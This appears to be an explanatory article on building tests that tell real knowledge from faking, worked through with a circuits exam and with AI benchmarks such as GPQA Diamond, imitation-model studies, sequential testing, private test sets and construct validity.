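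|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two bulbs share one loop. Which is brighter? | Neither | The first | Neither | Can't say |
| In that loop, plain wire replaces the second bulb. What happens to the first? | Brighter | No change | No change | Brighter |
| Two bulbs each have their own wires to the battery. One comes out. What happens to the other? | No change | No change | Brighter | Brighter |
| Current passes through bulb A, then splits between B and C. C comes out. What happens to A? | Dimmer | No change | No change | Brighter |

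In the last circuit, removing C breaks one of the two paths, so less total current flows and A gets dimmer. This is the only question that all three applicants get wrong. Each applicant gets exactly one of the other three questions right.

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, recommend the same approach for a harder problem, which is telling whether a model believes a claim or merely accepts it for the task at hand. The model's answers would usually be the same in either case, so they suggest changing the stakes, which should affect acceptance but not belief.

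An experienced electrician might answer the third question "slightly brighter", because a real battery's voltage rises a little when it has less to power. She would be marked wrong for knowing more than the examiner expected, so the question should specify that the voltage stays constant.

### Trying the questions on known groups

The table only predicts how fakers will answer. To test that prediction, the examiner needs to try the probes on two groups whose knowledge she has established in some other way, such as working electricians and people who are good at exams but have never studied circuits. The second group should have the same time, web access and reward for success as a real faker.

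If 90% of the electricians and 85% of the non-electricians answer a question correctly, a right answer has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06, so the question is hardly worth asking. If the electricians do worse than the non-electricians, the answer key may be wrong. But small trials can mislead. If 2 of 20 non-electricians get a question right, the true rate could plausibly be anything from 1% to 32%.

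David Rein and colleagues ran a large trial of this kind for GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry released in 2023. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), people who had or were studying for a doctorate in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts got 34%, despite spending over half an hour on average with unrestricted web access. Guessing would have given 25%, and GPT-4 scored 39%.

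Most published results are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that the experts got right and most of the non-experts got wrong. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from a company that tests AI models, gives 65% and 34% as the human scores on this subset, but those are the scores for the full set. The original trial can't provide fair scores for the subset either, because its answers determined which questions were included. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, from another testing company, says that no more than one of three non-experts got each question right. If the non-experts had guessed at random, they would have scored 17% on the questions chosen by this rule, because it removes many of their lucky guesses, but 25% if they guessed again. An examiner who picks questions this way should measure the pass rates on new people.

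Models have since overtaken both groups. By October 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 96.3% on Diamond. Vals AI had stopped testing new models on it, and Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped it from its overall index, because the best models' scores were too close to the maximum.

The gap between experts and non-experts shows that general intelligence and a web search weren't enough for those people in the time they had, but not how a model without the knowledge would score. The questions may have been in such a model's training data, or the model may use a cue that the non-experts missed. For example, Vals AI prints a question about two quantum states that last for different lengths of time. The task is to choose the difference in energy that would let someone clearly tell them apart. The right answer is the largest of the four options, 10,000 times the next largest. Somebody who had never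 studied quantum mechanics could choose it because a bigger difference should be easier to see.

Few questions probably have such an obvious cue, so a score of 96% needs another explanation, either memory or knowledge. An examiner can investigate by giving the model the four options without the question, and by testing it on new questions of the same kind written by experts. The human trial is still useful because it removes questions that anyone can look up and questions whose answers experts dispute.

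A model can't replace the people in these trials. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) discusses a comparison of models with 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where real people had shown none. Models also tend to exaggerate effect sizes, so a simulated trial could easily show a gap between knowers and fakers that doesn't exist. Hullman and colleagues accept simulations for trying out a design, and describe statistical methods that combine many simulated answers with a smaller number of real ones.

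### A deliberate imitator

An examiner who tests models can also build a faker by training one model to copy the style of another that knows the subject. She then gives both the same questions. If the copy does as well as the original on a question, that question probably measures style rather than knowledge.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) made such copies to see whether cheap imitation could match ChatGPT. They trained openly available models on up to 150 million tokens (words or parts of words), including many conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. About 70 raters compared the copies' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which, and judged about 70% of the copies' answers to be at least as good.

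The copies had learned ChatGPT's style very well. GPT-4 judged 57% of one model's answers to have an authoritative tone before this training and 98% afterwards, the same as for ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the copy also did so 81% of the time, compared with 83% for a second attempt by ChatGPT. The results were quite different on Natural Questions, a test of facts about Wikipedia topics.

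| Model | Score on Natural Questions |
|---|---|
| 13-billion-parameter model before imitation | 20 |
| After copying general ChatGPT conversations | 15 |
| After copying ChatGPT's answers to similar factual questions | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 |

The raters were not experts in the subjects and could easily miss errors in a confident answer. But some of the drop from 20 to 15 may be due to the format of the answers. The marking required an exact match, and a model trained on chatty conversations may put the right answer inside a long sentence. An examiner needs to rule this out, or she will underestimate what the model knows and overrate her questions.

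Training a model to imitate 6,000 questions and answers in the style of the test closed nearly two-thirds of the gap between the original model and ChatGPT. The model may have learned some new facts, or it may have learned only how to produce facts it already had, and Gudibande and colleagues favour the latter interpretation of this kind of training. If the question format is public, the examiner should therefore also try the questions on an imitator that has practised that format.

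Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitation conveyed style but very little ability, unless developers collected far more and better data. Developers have since collected such data. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them worked solutions from its R1 model. One with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of the problems from the 2024 AIME maths contest, compared with 47% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek had trained by trial and error. Pearl (2026), in *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated*, reports that developers who release their models openly often rely on this practice, called distillation, to make them more capable.

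A model that can solve new problems after studying another model's solutions has learned something, so it is no longer a faker by the definition used here. To build a control for the circuits test, the examiner should therefore train the imitator on an expert's answers about other subjects, so that it picks up the expert's manner without being taught about circuits.

### How many questions to ask

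The examiner should set the scoring rule before she sees any answers, or she may keep asking until she gets the result she expects. She can use the sequential test that the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. She starts with a likelihood ratio of 1 and multiplies it by the ratio for each answer. To keep both kinds of error to about 5%, she passes the candidate if the product reaches 19 (95/5) and fails them if it falls to 1/19.

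Suppose knowers get 90% of the questions right and fakers get 50%. A correct answer multiplies the total by 1.8 (0.9/0.5) and a wrong one by 0.2 (0.1/0.5). Five correct answers in a row bring the total to 18.9, just below the threshold, and a sixth brings it to 34. If fakers get only 10% right, each correct answer multiplies the total by 9, so two are enough.

| | Fakers get 50% right | Fakers get 10% right |
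|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in a row needed to pass | 6 | 2 |
| Wrong answers in a row needed to fail | 2 | 2 |
| Average number of questions for a knower | 8.6 | 2.4 |
| Average number of questions for a faker | 6.5 | 2.4 |
| Actual rate of each error | About 3% | About 1% |

If fakers get 50% of the questions right, a test of fixed length would need 13 questions and a pass mark of 10 to keep both error rates below 5%. Stopping early therefore saves some time, but using questions that fakers usually get wrong saves much more. ChatGPT got 31% of the questions in Natural Questions right and its general imitator got 15%, so an examiner using similar questions would need about 40 on average to tell the two apart.

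The threshold of 19 suits a college where about half the applicants know the subject. If only a tenth do, the college needs a ratio of 171 to be 95% sure that an applicant knows it. Reaching that ratio takes nine correct answers in a row when fakers get half the questions right.

### When one trick works on every question

Multiplying the ratios assumes that a faker who gets one question right is no more likely to get the next one right. This isn't true if the same trick works on both.

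Suppose the examiner, to catch people who think bulbs use up the current, asks only about bulbs in a single loop, where the right answer is always that they are equally bright. Suppose also that half the fakers always give this answer and the other half never do. Half the fakers still get each question right, as she assumed in her calculation. But half of them also get six right in a row, when she expected fewer than 2% to. Since 53% of knowers get six in a row, the likelihood ratio is 1.06 instead of 34.

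Even a few fakers with a trick that never fails can spoil the test. Suppose a tenth of the fakers have one, and the others do well enough to bring the fakers' average score to 50%. The true likelihood ratio for an unbroken run of correct answers then peaks at just over 5 after the fifth answer. It falls as the run continues, because knowers occasionally make mistakes and are therefore less likely to keep up a long run than fakers with the trick.

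The examiner can look for this in her trial by comparing people's total scores. If fakers had an independent 50% chance of getting each of 20 questions right, nearly all would score between 6 and 14. A group with almost full marks suggests a trick, and she can ask those people how they did it. She should then add questions on which the trick gives the wrong answer, like the one with bulbs A, B and C. If some questions still look too similar, it is safer to count them as one.

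### Secrecy and fresh questions

Pass rates from a trial become outdated if the questions leak. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis raised the share of its index that depends on private test material from 20% to 40%, to make it harder for companies to prepare models for the test. The next month, it announced a version in which the share was 60% (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

When that version appeared, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, fell from fourth place to ninth. Pearl describes the private questions as a defence against companies that train models on published ones, but he also quotes the physicist Stephen Hsu, who believes that Chinese companies haven't prioritised maths and science. The new version also added some tests and dropped others, so the fall doesn't show how much the secrecy mattered. To measure that, an examiner could write twice as many questions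 as she needs and toss a coin to decide which to publish. If a later model does clearly better on the published ones, publication is the likely reason.

Keeping questions secret makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the answer key. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that public benchmarks let other people reproduce and verify the results. Private questions can also leak, because testing a model on its developer's computers requires sending the questions there. A reasonable compromise is to publish the method, the trial results and any questions no longer in use.

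Another solution is to use material too new to have been in training. OpenAI did this for a test of whether models can exploit known security flaws. Its models might already have learned about the older flaws, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes a set of maths problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. These problems have no published answers for a model to memorise.

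A test can also become less useful as candidates improve. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved fewer than 10% of that benchmark's hardest problems in early 2026, while Fable 5 solved 88%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 98%. A test that all the best models pass can't rank them, but it can still separate real knowledge from faking, just as a simple sum shows who can add. Epoch AI recommends that new tests give up at least one of the usual conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking and a level that human experts can beat. Giving up easy marking has a drawback, because a vague standard makes bluffing easier.

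### Whether a test measures what its name says

A test is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. When that thing is abstract, such as knowledge or reasoning, researchers call this construct validity. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences and found that many designers skip the steps described here.

| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
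|---|---|
| Defined what they were measuring | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the test measures it | 53% |
| Compared models with people | 32% |
| Used statistical tests or gave margins of error | 16% |

These figures are approximate because reviewers who read the same papers agreed only moderately. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out tests that companies released without a conference paper. Bean and colleagues also warn against borrowing questions from other tests. For example, AIME doesn't allow calculators, so its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, and a good score is little evidence of skill at harder arithmetic.

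Even when knowledge is carefully defined, the questions may not measure it. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings from the usable benchmarks. Rankings from knowledge tests agreed with those from reasoning tests about as much as they agreed with each other. A model's rank on a knowledge test is therefore little evidence of its knowledge in particular. This doesn't prove that knowledge and reasoning are the same, because the rankings may agree simply because some models are better at nearly everything, and Desai and colleagues didn't adjust for that.

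The format of a test can matter more than its subject. Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, sharing an answer format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a subject did. Tests marked by an AI model produced especially similar rankings. Ananya mentions a study of 11 models in which reordering the options in multiple-choice questions could change the scores.

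Artificial Analysis has an index for models that make decisions. It includes private knowledge questions, questions with an option to decline, and checks that a decision stays the same when the options are reordered or reworded. The last check catches models whose answers depend on the layout, but a model with a consistent misconception would still pass.

The college can check its circuits test by also giving some applicants a multiple-choice test in an unrelated subject, such as history, and a practical test in which they predict what real bulbs will do and then wire them up. Scores on the circuits test should correlate more strongly with the practical results than with the history scores. If the reverse is true, the circuits questions are probably measuring skill at multiple-choice tests.
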